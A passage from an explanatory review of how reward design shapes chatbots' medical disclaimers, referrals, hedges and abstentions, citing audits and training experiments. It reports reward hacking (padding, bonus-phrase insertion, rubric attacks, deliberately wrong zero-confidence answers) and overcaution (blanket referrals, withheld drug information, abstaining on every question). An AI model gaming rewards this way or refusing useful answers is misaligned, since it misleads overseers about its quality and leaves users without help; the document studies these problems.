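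Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, and found that answers satisfying more safety-disclaimer criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.42) and to contain more false claims (0.19). The correlation with the share of claims that were false was only 0.03. This pattern fits a policy that writes more of everything as training goes on, including referrals and mistakes. It isn't evidence that a referral makes the rest of an answer less accurate. The researchers didn't train a policy with the safety-disclaimer criteria removed or given less weight, which would have isolated the effect of those criteria, and they ran each configuration only once.

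Work on other rubrics supports part of the explanation. Dai and colleagues had a model attack automatically written rubrics by producing answers that were as useless as possible but still scored well. Of 12,147 successful attacks across medicine, law, finance and science, a third contained wrong content that no criterion penalised. When the researchers repaired the rubrics, they kept a new criterion only if it favoured an honest answer over the attack. About four fifths of the criteria they kept still rewarded answers for including something, which suggests that penalties are hard to write even for someone trying to write them.

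A developer could instead warn the judge about disclaimers. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, tell their medical judge not to give a high score "just because the model included a disclaimer". This warning could help with a broad criterion, such as whether an answer is safe, but it can't help much when the criterion is only whether the answer recommends a professional, because a stock referral meets it.

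### Advice that makes up for a missed emergency

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the way rubrics add up points. In its experiment, training Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts raised coverage, the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation, from 26.6 to 32.1. But appropriateness, the score on the consensus criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria include whether an emergency referral is clear.

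The trained policy wrote nearly four times as much as the original model, and important advice could get lost in its long replies. In one case, the instruction to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The reply to "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long, and the judge marked it as failing both consensus criteria.

The usual method checks each criterion separately and adds up the points:

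summed reward = points of all criteria met / total positive points

The study's alternative puts related criteria in groups and pays for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

grouped reward = points of all groups fully met / total points of all groups

An invented rubric for the feverish baby shows the difference. It has 16 points in two groups and is applied to replies from two chatbots. The first chatbot gives only the urgent advice. The second gives tips for home care but never tells the parent when to get help.

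| Criterion | Group | Points | Urgent advice only | Home tips, no urgent advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States clearly when to seek emergency care | Urgency | 5 | Met | Missed |
| Asks the baby's age | Urgency | 3 | Met | Met |
| Suggests fluids | Home care | 3 | Missed | Met |
| Suggests light clothing | Home care | 3 | Missed | Met |
| Gives a safe dose of fever medicine | Home care | 2 | Missed | Missed |
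| **Summed reward** | | | 8/16 = 0.50 | 9/16 = 0.56 |
| **Grouped reward** | | | 8/16 = 0.50 | 0/16 = 0 |

The sum favours the reply without the urgent advice, because fluids and light clothing earn more than the five points it misses. Grouping reverses the order but doesn't completely solve the problem, because points still add up across groups, as the study acknowledges. If the second chatbot also gave a safe dose, it would complete the home-care group and earn 0.50, the same as the reply that got the emergency right.

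The study also measured the incentive by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again. On a 100-point scale, naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a simple rewording. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by 0.3 points. The study didn't test a needless referral, but there is little reason to expect a different result unless some criterion penalised it.

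They then trained more policies, keeping the criteria the same or changing them in specific ways. Each result for a trained policy is an average over three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
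| Sum, plus one criterion on answering what was asked | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. Rewriting each group as a short description, with conditions that void its points, raised the recovery to 10.8 points. Answers that were 42% shorter recovered only about one point, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. Asking the judge for a single overall score worked about as well as the rewritten groups. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on an all-or-nothing rule, and may come from no longer awarding points for each criterion separately.

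The paper's own results suggest that the medical criteria share the blame, although it concludes that they "are not to blame". Adding one criterion to the ordinary sum, for addressing the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking, recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. This fits the explanation by Mahmoud and colleagues that the rubrics omit important faults. The gain is less surprising because, as the paper points out, the added criterion covers nearly the same qualities as the test. The two explanations are compatible, since a sum does the most harm when little in it penalises padding.

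The size of the loss also depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell by 28 points when scored by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, by 19 when scored by GPT-5.6 Luna, and by only 8 when scored by Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. On all three judges' scores, training with the sum made the answers less appropriate, and grouping recovered about a third to a half of the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians' labels on the consensus criteria nearly as well as the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). On hedging criteria the gap was slightly wider, at 0.61 against 0.66.

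### When a referral is the right answer

A doctor might object that advising a visit is often good medicine, since a chatbot can't examine an abdomen and some symptoms need a blood test or a scan. The original model in the Mahmoud study met only about a quarter of the safety-disclaimer criteria, and the trained policy met 60%. The policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.21 to 0.32. If the disclaimer criteria were sound, much of the rise in disclaimers was an improvement, and the decline in overall quality could have come entirely from the false claims and padding that appeared with them.

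The neck-pain criterion is an example of a useful referral. It requires the chatbot to name the particular changes that should prompt a visit, which the user may not know, rather than send everyone with a stiff neck to a clinic. "Consult a healthcare provider before taking any action" is much weaker, because it would fit almost any question and doesn't help the user judge how serious the problem is.

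Grouping doesn't remove the reward for caution, either. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prints part of a training rubric for a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. One criterion gives 9 points, about 4% of the total, to an answer that "avoids stating a single certain diagnosis". In the grouped version, an answer that states a definite diagnosis loses all the points in a group worth 118, or 51% of the total. Leaving out the recommendation for urgent medical evaluation loses another 59 points, or 25%. Grouping therefore makes both the hedge and the referral matter far more, and both seem right in this case because the cause is unknown and might be internal bleeding.

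The grouped rubric no longer gives points for a referral alone. The emergency group also requires the chatbot to tell the user not to eat or drink, in case they need surgery, so a stock "please see a doctor" at the end of a long answer would earn nothing from that group. When the rubric sums points for separate items, that line can earn points even without the rest of the emergency advice.

A referral criterion is easier to defend when the rubric also deducts points for referring people who don't need it. Suppose a referral earns 0.1 on the 40% of questions where a doctor would want one, and loses c on the other 60%. Adding one to every answer raises the average reward whenever 0.6 × c is less than 0.4 × 0.1, or c is below about 0.07. With no penalty, a policy can earn every referral point by referring everyone, so the reward doesn't train it to recognize which patients need a doctor. The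 policies in CHERRL similarly learned to add whatever phrase earned a bonus.

Neither training study counted how often its policy recommended a doctor to people who didn't need one. The rise from 25.6% to 60.4% covers only cases where a criterion required a disclaimer, so the policy could have learned to recognise those cases or could have added a referral to every answer. The rise also doesn't show how often released chatbots give referrals, because their developers use other rewards as well.

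## Medical disclaimers in released chatbots

Chatbots still refer most people with health questions to a professional, but many no longer mention that they aren't professionals themselves. Recent audits found referrals in 85% to 97% of answers, and one found that this disclaimer had fallen to about 1% of answers. Rubrics that reward referrals and raters who dislike disclaimers could together produce that pattern, but the audits examined finished models, so they can't show which rewards shaped them.

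### From 26.3% to 0.97%

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. They collected 500 questions that people type into search engines and health sites, 100 on each of five topics. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin images, with prompts such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Each model got every question or image three times between February and April 2025.

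An answer counted as having a disclaimer only if it said the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice. The researchers searched for such phrases automatically and reviewed the results by hand. They deliberately left out referrals, so an answer ending with "I suggest you consult your physician" counted as having no disclaimer.

Medical disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the model released in 2022, 12.4% from models released in 2023, 7.5% from those released in 2024 and 0.97% from those released in 2025. The researchers ran all the tests in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. The 2025 figure averages four models: GPT-4.5 (0%), Grok 3 (0%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.8%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.1%).

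The decline was probably less steady than it looks from the yearly averages. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, which raises the 2024 average. If the nine models listed for that year count equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3%. Comparing only OpenAI's models avoids differences between developers. Their rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5.

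The topic also made a large difference:

| Topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo | All models |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Medication safety | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The chatbots almost never included a disclaimer when answering questions about drug interactions, although a wrong answer could do serious harm. Sharma and colleagues suggest that company policies may prioritize emotionally sensitive subjects over clinical accuracy.

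For images, the reported rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 2025 figure looks wrong. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on skin images, and on just 3.1% of those. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average across the four models is about 10.4%, so a misplaced decimal point would explain the published figure.

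*Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, another image study, found disclaimers far more often. They appeared in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about hip X-rays in cerebral palsy, 76.8% of Gemini's and 60.0% of Claude's. Sharma and colleagues had found them in at most 11.7% of GPT-4o's answers about mammograms. The hip study used a somewhat broader definition, counting any explicit statement that the model couldn't give formal medical advice or a diagnosis. The prompts also differed, and either difference could have a large effect on the rates.

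### Referrals in 85% of answers, disclaimers in 11%

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited 41 models from eight developers on mental health. They wrote 19 cases, covering conditions such as depression and panic disorder, and told each from the perspectives of a clinician, a caregiver and the patient. Each prompt combined a case with one of five questions, such as "What would you recommend for me?" They ran every prompt three times on each model, which produced 35,055 answers. GPT-5.6 Luna checked each answer for a referral and for a statement that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified.

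In the study, 85% of answers contained referrals and 11% contained disclaimers. Referrals appeared in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers but 66% of answers to clinicians, and disclaimers appeared in 14% and 6%. The models seem to adjust to the reader, since adding "see a doctor" to every answer wouldn't produce that gap. But the clinician's version of the prompt also always named the diagnosis when there was one, while most of the patients' and caregivers' versions described only symptoms.

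The 85% may be somewhat high, since in the validation sample the AI judge found referrals in 85% of answers and human coders found them in 74%. The coders agreed well on disclaimers but often disagreed about what counted as a referral.

Disclaimer rates varied enormously between models. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91% and accounted for about a fifth of all disclaimers in the audit. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across developers or generations, but in several product lines, later models gave disclaimers less often than earlier ones. The table compares earlier and later models on the patients' version of the cases.

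| Models compared | Referrals | Disclaimers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo → GPT-5.5 | 94% → 100% | 12% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → 3.7 Flash | 98% → 93% | 31% → 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus → 3.7 Plus | 99% → 100% | 91% → 51% |
| Kimi K2.6 → K3 | 99% → 95% | 27% → 1% |
| Grok 4.3 → 4.6 | 98% → 100% | 56% → 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Sonnet 5 | 95% → 94% | 2% → 3% |

Referrals stayed near 100% in every row, even where there were almost no disclaimers. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the earlier audit, but its successors gave many. xAI may have changed its training, or the mental health cases may have prompted disclaimers that short search questions didn't.

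### Why the two audits can both be right

Most of the gap between 0.97% and 85% comes from counting different things. "Talk to your doctor about this" counts towards the 85% but not the 0.97%. The fairer comparison is between 0.97% and 11%. By that measure, the typical model in the later audit, at under 2%, is close to the 2025 models in the earlier one. Much of the remaining gap comes from a minority of models that Sharma and colleagues didn't test, including Qwen 3.5 Plus.

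How often a chatbot gives disclaimers also depends on the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is in both audits, gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers to mental health searches but in only 4% to 24% of its answers to the written cases, depending on who was asking. Both audits covered much the same kind of statement, so the wording of the questions probably explains a good part of the difference. But OpenAI could also have changed the model between the tests, and automatic phrase matching can give different results from an AI judge.

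In a third audit, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real messages from online medical services to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. They rated disclaimers and referrals on a single scale, scoring each answer by the strongest caution it contained, from none, through a general disclaimer, to an urgent referral. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to see a professional, at least if the symptoms got worse. Grok 3 gave a direct or urgent referral in 89% of its answers, although it scored zero for disclaimers in the audit by Sharma and colleagues.

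The same data give a rough idea of how often chatbots refer people who may not need it. A doctor and a psychologist judged that 77 of the 227 messages described symptoms for which online advice was enough to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4 told the user outright to see a professional in all but 26 of its answers. Even if all 26 exceptions were among the 77 low-urgency cases, at least 51 of those cases (66%) got an outright referral. The same arithmetic gives minimums of 52 for GPT-4o, 54 for Grok 3 and 20 for DeepSeek V3. The true minimums may be lower, because GPT-4o rated the answers and was less likely than doctors to classify a referral as conditional on symptoms getting worse.

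However, all four models gave stronger advice for more serious symptoms. Low-urgency messages made up at most 10% of those that got an urgent referral.

Chatbots sometimes give less information when they refer a patient to a doctor. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked an open question about treatment, the 41 models in *Curbside Chatbots* recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians but 18% of answers to patients. When they mentioned it to patients or caregivers, they usually also mentioned a prescriber but almost never gave a dose. This caution may be sensible, particularly when the patient hasn't named a diagnosis, but a patient who never hears of the drug can't ask a doctor about it.

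### What could have removed the disclaimers

Three versions of GPT-4o offer the best clue about the cause. The May 2024 version gave disclaimers for 11.7% of mammograms, the August version for 1.7% and the November version for none. Such a fast change in a model with the same name suggests that OpenAI altered something in its later training, which could have been the reward, the example answers or the policy behind them.

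The reward explanation fits other findings. Chatbot Arena users disliked cautious answers with disclaimers, and medical rubrics often reward referrals. A model trained on both kinds of reward would tend to drop disclaimers but keep referrals. But GPT-3.5 Turbo was also trained on human preferences, and it gave disclaimers in most of its answers to mental health searches. Preference training can evidently preserve disclaimers, or add them if raters are told to favor them.

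Moonshot's models show that it is risky to infer a model's behaviour from a published rule. The company's report on Kimi K2 describes a ban on explicit disclaimers. The later Kimi K2.6 still gave them in 27% of its answers to patients, while K3 did so in 1%. Moonshot may have changed the rules between models, so these figures don't show that the ban failed.

A company could also remove disclaimers because it has put the warning somewhere else. Flathers and colleagues note that developers limit medical advice in their terms of use and warn people in their apps not to depend on a chatbot for it. If a notice always appears under the chat box, repeating the warning in every answer may seem unnecessary. The audits would have missed such notices because they accessed the models through developers' programming interfaces rather than the consumer apps. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners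 of Homeopathy*, refusals to recommend a remedy clustered by date and by chatbot, which the researchers took as a sign that companies had modified their systems.

Across all the medical images, Sharma and colleagues found that more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. This is weak evidence that models dropped disclaimers because they had become more reliable. Newer models tend to be more accurate, so anything else that changed over the same years would produce the same correlation. If reliability were the reason, we might expect the remaining disclaimers to appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no linear relationship with how often its answers were potentially harmful, though the comparison covered only ten eye emergencies,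 too few to settle the matter.

Models seem to add disclaimers more often when a case looks serious, which is different from when they are likely to be wrong. GPT-4 Turbo gave disclaimers for 34% of mammograms overall and 52% of the most suspicious ones.

Prompts can have a large effect too. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, a study of questions about Kawasaki disease, Gemini 1.5 gave a disclaimer or referral in 20.0% of answers with one prompt and 77.3% with another. Differences in prompts can't easily explain the decline Sharma and colleagues found, because they gave every model the same questions. But released chatbots also have a system prompt, standing instructions from the developer that could add or remove disclaimers. Flathers and colleagues used no system prompt, and Reis and colleagues used only "You are a helpful assistant."

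A developer could use the reward model behind each release to score pairs of answers that differ only in whether they include "I am not a doctor". It could then train two copies of a model, one with that difference in score removed, to estimate how much of the decline in disclaimers the difference causes.

### How hedges change the answers people give

Whether the decline matters depends on how the phrases affect readers. The strongest experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* by Kim, Liao and colleagues, tested hedges. In it, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on a random half of the answers, worded in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…")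 and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but…"). Everyone could look things up.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised users' accuracy by nearly nine points. The four-point gain from impersonal hedges wasn't statistically significant. People without the AI were the most accurate and finished faster, but this is weak evidence about better systems because this one was wrong half the time.

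The hedges helped even though they carried no information about which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues also compared plain and hedged answers within each group that saw both. The table shows how often people answered correctly:

| Type of hedge | AI right, plain | AI right, hedged | AI wrong, plain | AI wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

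A first-person hedge lowered readers' accuracy by three points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. Random first-person hedges would therefore help readers only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the cut-off is about 57%. If the AI was right 90% of the time, random first-person hedges would lower readers' accuracy by about two points. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a chatbot's hedges need to become better targeted as its answers improve.

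Much of the benefit of first-person hedges seems to have come from general wariness. People in the group that saw these hedges answered correctly 75.7% of the time after a hedged answer and 73.6% after a plain one, compared with 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges. Seeing some hedges may have made people check every answer more carefully. With around 100 people per group, chance differences between the groups could also have contributed.

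When the system used first-person hedges, people's desire to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but their belief in its trustworthiness barely changed. If a company rewarded its chatbot for making people want to use it again, training could therefore remove hedges that were helping them get the right answer.

### Disclaimers lower trust more easily than they improve decisions

Tests of disclaimers have found weaker or less consistent effects. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Seven of the replies had a disclaimer, and the disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Five of the 15 replies gave advice that the researchers had classed as inaccurate. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by two points on a seven-point scale, but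 36% of people still thought the inaccurate advice about a headache with visual disturbance was accurate.

That survey can't isolate the disclaimer's effect, because the researchers didn't vary it independently of accuracy and tone. They also counted "Please consult a healthcare provider", a referral, as a disclaimer. Still, *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also reports that disclaimers did little to reduce trust in advice that already seemed credible. Its participants trusted medical and wellness text more than financial or AI-generated text, and moving the disclaimer made no significant difference.

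A longer warning can lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards explaining the risks of language models. Some cards dealt specifically with health, and some explained how errors arise. Everyone then went through five simulated health conversations. The cards reduced trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific ones reduced it further.

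But the cards didn't make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew more about AI were more confident with the cards than with the generic disclaimer, while people who enjoy analytical thinking less were less confident. Zhou, Tu and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone made better decisions, so the fall in trust could reflect healthy scepticism or a reluctance to use good advice. The experiment also had no group without a warning, so it can't show what effect the generic disclaimer had.

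The clearest positive result predates ChatGPT. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, had 32 people put medication questions to simulated voice assistants, which always gave harmful advice. In some conversations, the assistant also told the user to talk to a doctor before acting on the advice. People who heard this were much more likely to say they would contact a professional first.

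The message that Bickmore and colleagues call a disclaimer was a referral to a doctor, and "I am not a doctor" might not have had the same effect. The experiment recorded intentions rather than actions. Because all the advice was harmful, it also couldn't measure the downside of sending someone to a doctor after a good answer.

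## Rewards that pay for doubt only when it is warranted

To teach a model which answers to hedge, a reward has to depend on correctness. PPO-M and PPO-C use preference scores as a stand-in for correctness, and removing the hedging direction from a reward model only cancels a fixed bias. The hedge-count penalty in *ClaimDiff-RL* reduces the reward by the same share whether or not the doubt was justified. Rewards that other researchers have built from known answers work fairly well on short factual questions, although a badly chosen one can teach a model to say "I don't know" to everything.

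### Why ordinary grading favours a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but under its grading scale "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer containing made-up facts.

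OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

The argument applies to abstention but not to hedges. "I think it's 30 September" earns the full point if the date is right and the grader ignores "I think". In principle, then, all-or-nothing grading neither rewards nor punishes hedges, though the AI judges in EMBER often rejected right answers that were hedged.

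Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question how confident it should be before answering. If the target is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). A model with probability p of being right then expects this from answering:

average score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

Answering earns a positive average score only when p, the chance of being right, is above the confidence target t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a 50% target and 9 at a 90% target. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 1, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini would score −51, both below the 0 that a model would score by always abstaining.

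The proposal concerns benchmarks, and the paper doesn't test whether changing them would change how developers train models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same argument against using accuracy as the headline measure in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *TruthRL* (2025) provides more direct evidence by using the two kinds of grading as training rewards. A reward for correctness alone quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while one that scored abstention above a wrong answer preserved it.

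### How much "I don't know" should be worth

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the value of abstaining to see how two small models responded. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" a set amount r. Answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. Abstaining therefore pays when 2p − 1 is less than r, which means:

p < (1 + r) / 2

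When the reward for abstaining is r = −0.25, a model with less than a 37.5% chance of being right earns a higher reward on average by abstaining than by answering, because the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the penalty for abstaining.

The researchers trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B on MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The table shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

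| r | Abstaining pays below | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41 |

At r = −0.5, neither model abstained. This makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is the threshold for answering.

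Granite's accuracy before training can also explain its sudden switch between r = −0.25 and r = 0. A model that can't tell easy questions from hard ones does best to answer everything if its overall accuracy is above the threshold, and nothing if it is below. Granite got 46.8% right before training, which is above the 37.5% threshold at r = −0.25 but below the 50% threshold at r = 0. Qwen got 67.5% right, which is above all four thresholds, so it had less incentive to stop answering. The same r can therefore have little effect on one model and make another stop answering.

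Granite could partly distinguish the questions it could answer from those it couldn't, since at r = 0 it got 15 of every 21 attempted questions right. At r = 0.3 it stopped making that distinction and abstained on every question. This earns 0.30 points per question, while behaving as it did at r = 0 would have earned 0.32. The difference in reward is tiny, but the user loses far more because the model no longer answers anything.

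Jha and colleagues conclude that values of r from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. This clearly does not hold for Granite at the upper end of that range. At r = 0.3, Qwen made 22 fewer errors per 100 questions than the original model without an abstention option, but it also gave 20 fewer right answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a wrong medical answer is than none. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

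The training algorithm may also have contributed to the collapse. Jha and colleagues used GRPO, which can turn a tiny bonus for hedging into a strong push to hedge. If seven of eight answers are wrong and one is "I don't know", the abstention gets the same boost whether r is 0.3 or −0.9. *KARL* (2026) reports that groups containing only errors and abstentions dominate what a model learns about abstaining early in training. Once the model abstains in every answer to a question, all the rewards are equal and it stops learning from that question. A model can therefore get stuck abstaining before it has had time to improve at the task.

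Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, try to avoid the problem by adjusting the reward for abstaining based on how consistent the model's answers are. Their method kept accuracy at its original level but beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

The opposite failure appeared when Jha and colleagues trained Granite on open-ended maths problems. The model almost never said "I don't know" before training, so training with r = −0.25 had almost no abstentions to reinforce. It ended with 66% right, 34% wrong and no abstentions. To introduce abstentions, they fine-tuned another copy on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", then trained it with r = −0.5. That copy abstained on 39% of problems and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Per 100 problems, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers than the first copy, but also 31 fewer right ones. Its average reward was about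 −0.1, against 0.32 for the first copy. Teaching a model to abstain at random seems to be a poor way to introduce the phrase.

For medical diagnosis, *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only if its confidence is above 100/101, or about 99%. A chatbot that was 95% sure that antibiotics won't cure a cold would have to say "I don't know", even though most people would rather hear the answer and how sure the chatbot is.

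### A squared penalty for misjudged confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one at full confidence loses 1. If the answer is right with probability p, the average works out as:

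average reward = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, p. If that chance is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for stating 0.6 and only 0.20 for stating 1.0. A small misjudgement reduces the reward only slightly, since stating 0.5 still gives an average of 0.35. PPO-C, by contrast, favours stating the highest or lowest possible confidence.

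An honest model earns p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, that incentive would disappear. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and receive a perfect calibration score of 0, while an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right would average −0.24. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and shows it can happen on practical datasets.

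Damani and colleagues warn against replacing the squared term with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, because it has no lower limit. With that score, the honest 60% answer would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, which is less than the 0 that the deliberately wrong answer would still earn.

The squared reward is closely related to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. Stating a confidence of q amounts to answering at every target below q and abstaining at every target above it. If we multiply the scores at each target t by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one earns −q²/2. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is exactly the reward above. With the squared reward, however, the developer doesn't have to pick a threshold, and a reader who needs 90% certainty can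 apply that standard to the stated number.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and separately on maths problems. They compared their reward with one that scored only correctness.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy: correctness only | Accuracy: with squared term | Calibration error: correctness only | Calibration error: with squared term |
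|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Maths | Maths | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Maths | Five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Accuracy barely changed on the tasks the models had trained on, and the calibration error fell sharply. The model trained for correctness alone seems to have given near-certain confidence scores on every HotpotQA question, since its calibration error of 0.37 equals the share of questions it got wrong. The squared term also raised the AUC on HotpotQA from 0.50 to 0.69, so the confidence scores now helped separate right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, the repairs by Leng and colleagues mostly lowered confidence on all answers.

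HotpotQA may have made this easy to learn, because the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the questions, and a model can learn to notice missing evidence. On the other datasets, the error was still large, at above 0.2. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

Changing the reward reduced calibration error much more than asking the model to reason about its uncertainty. On HotpotQA, prompting alone lowered the error from 0.37 to 0.34 for the model rewarded only for correctness. The model trained with the squared term had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

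*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that such models tend to state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce during training. If it nearly always states 90% or 95%, it will rarely learn that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

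### Text that lets a reader forecast

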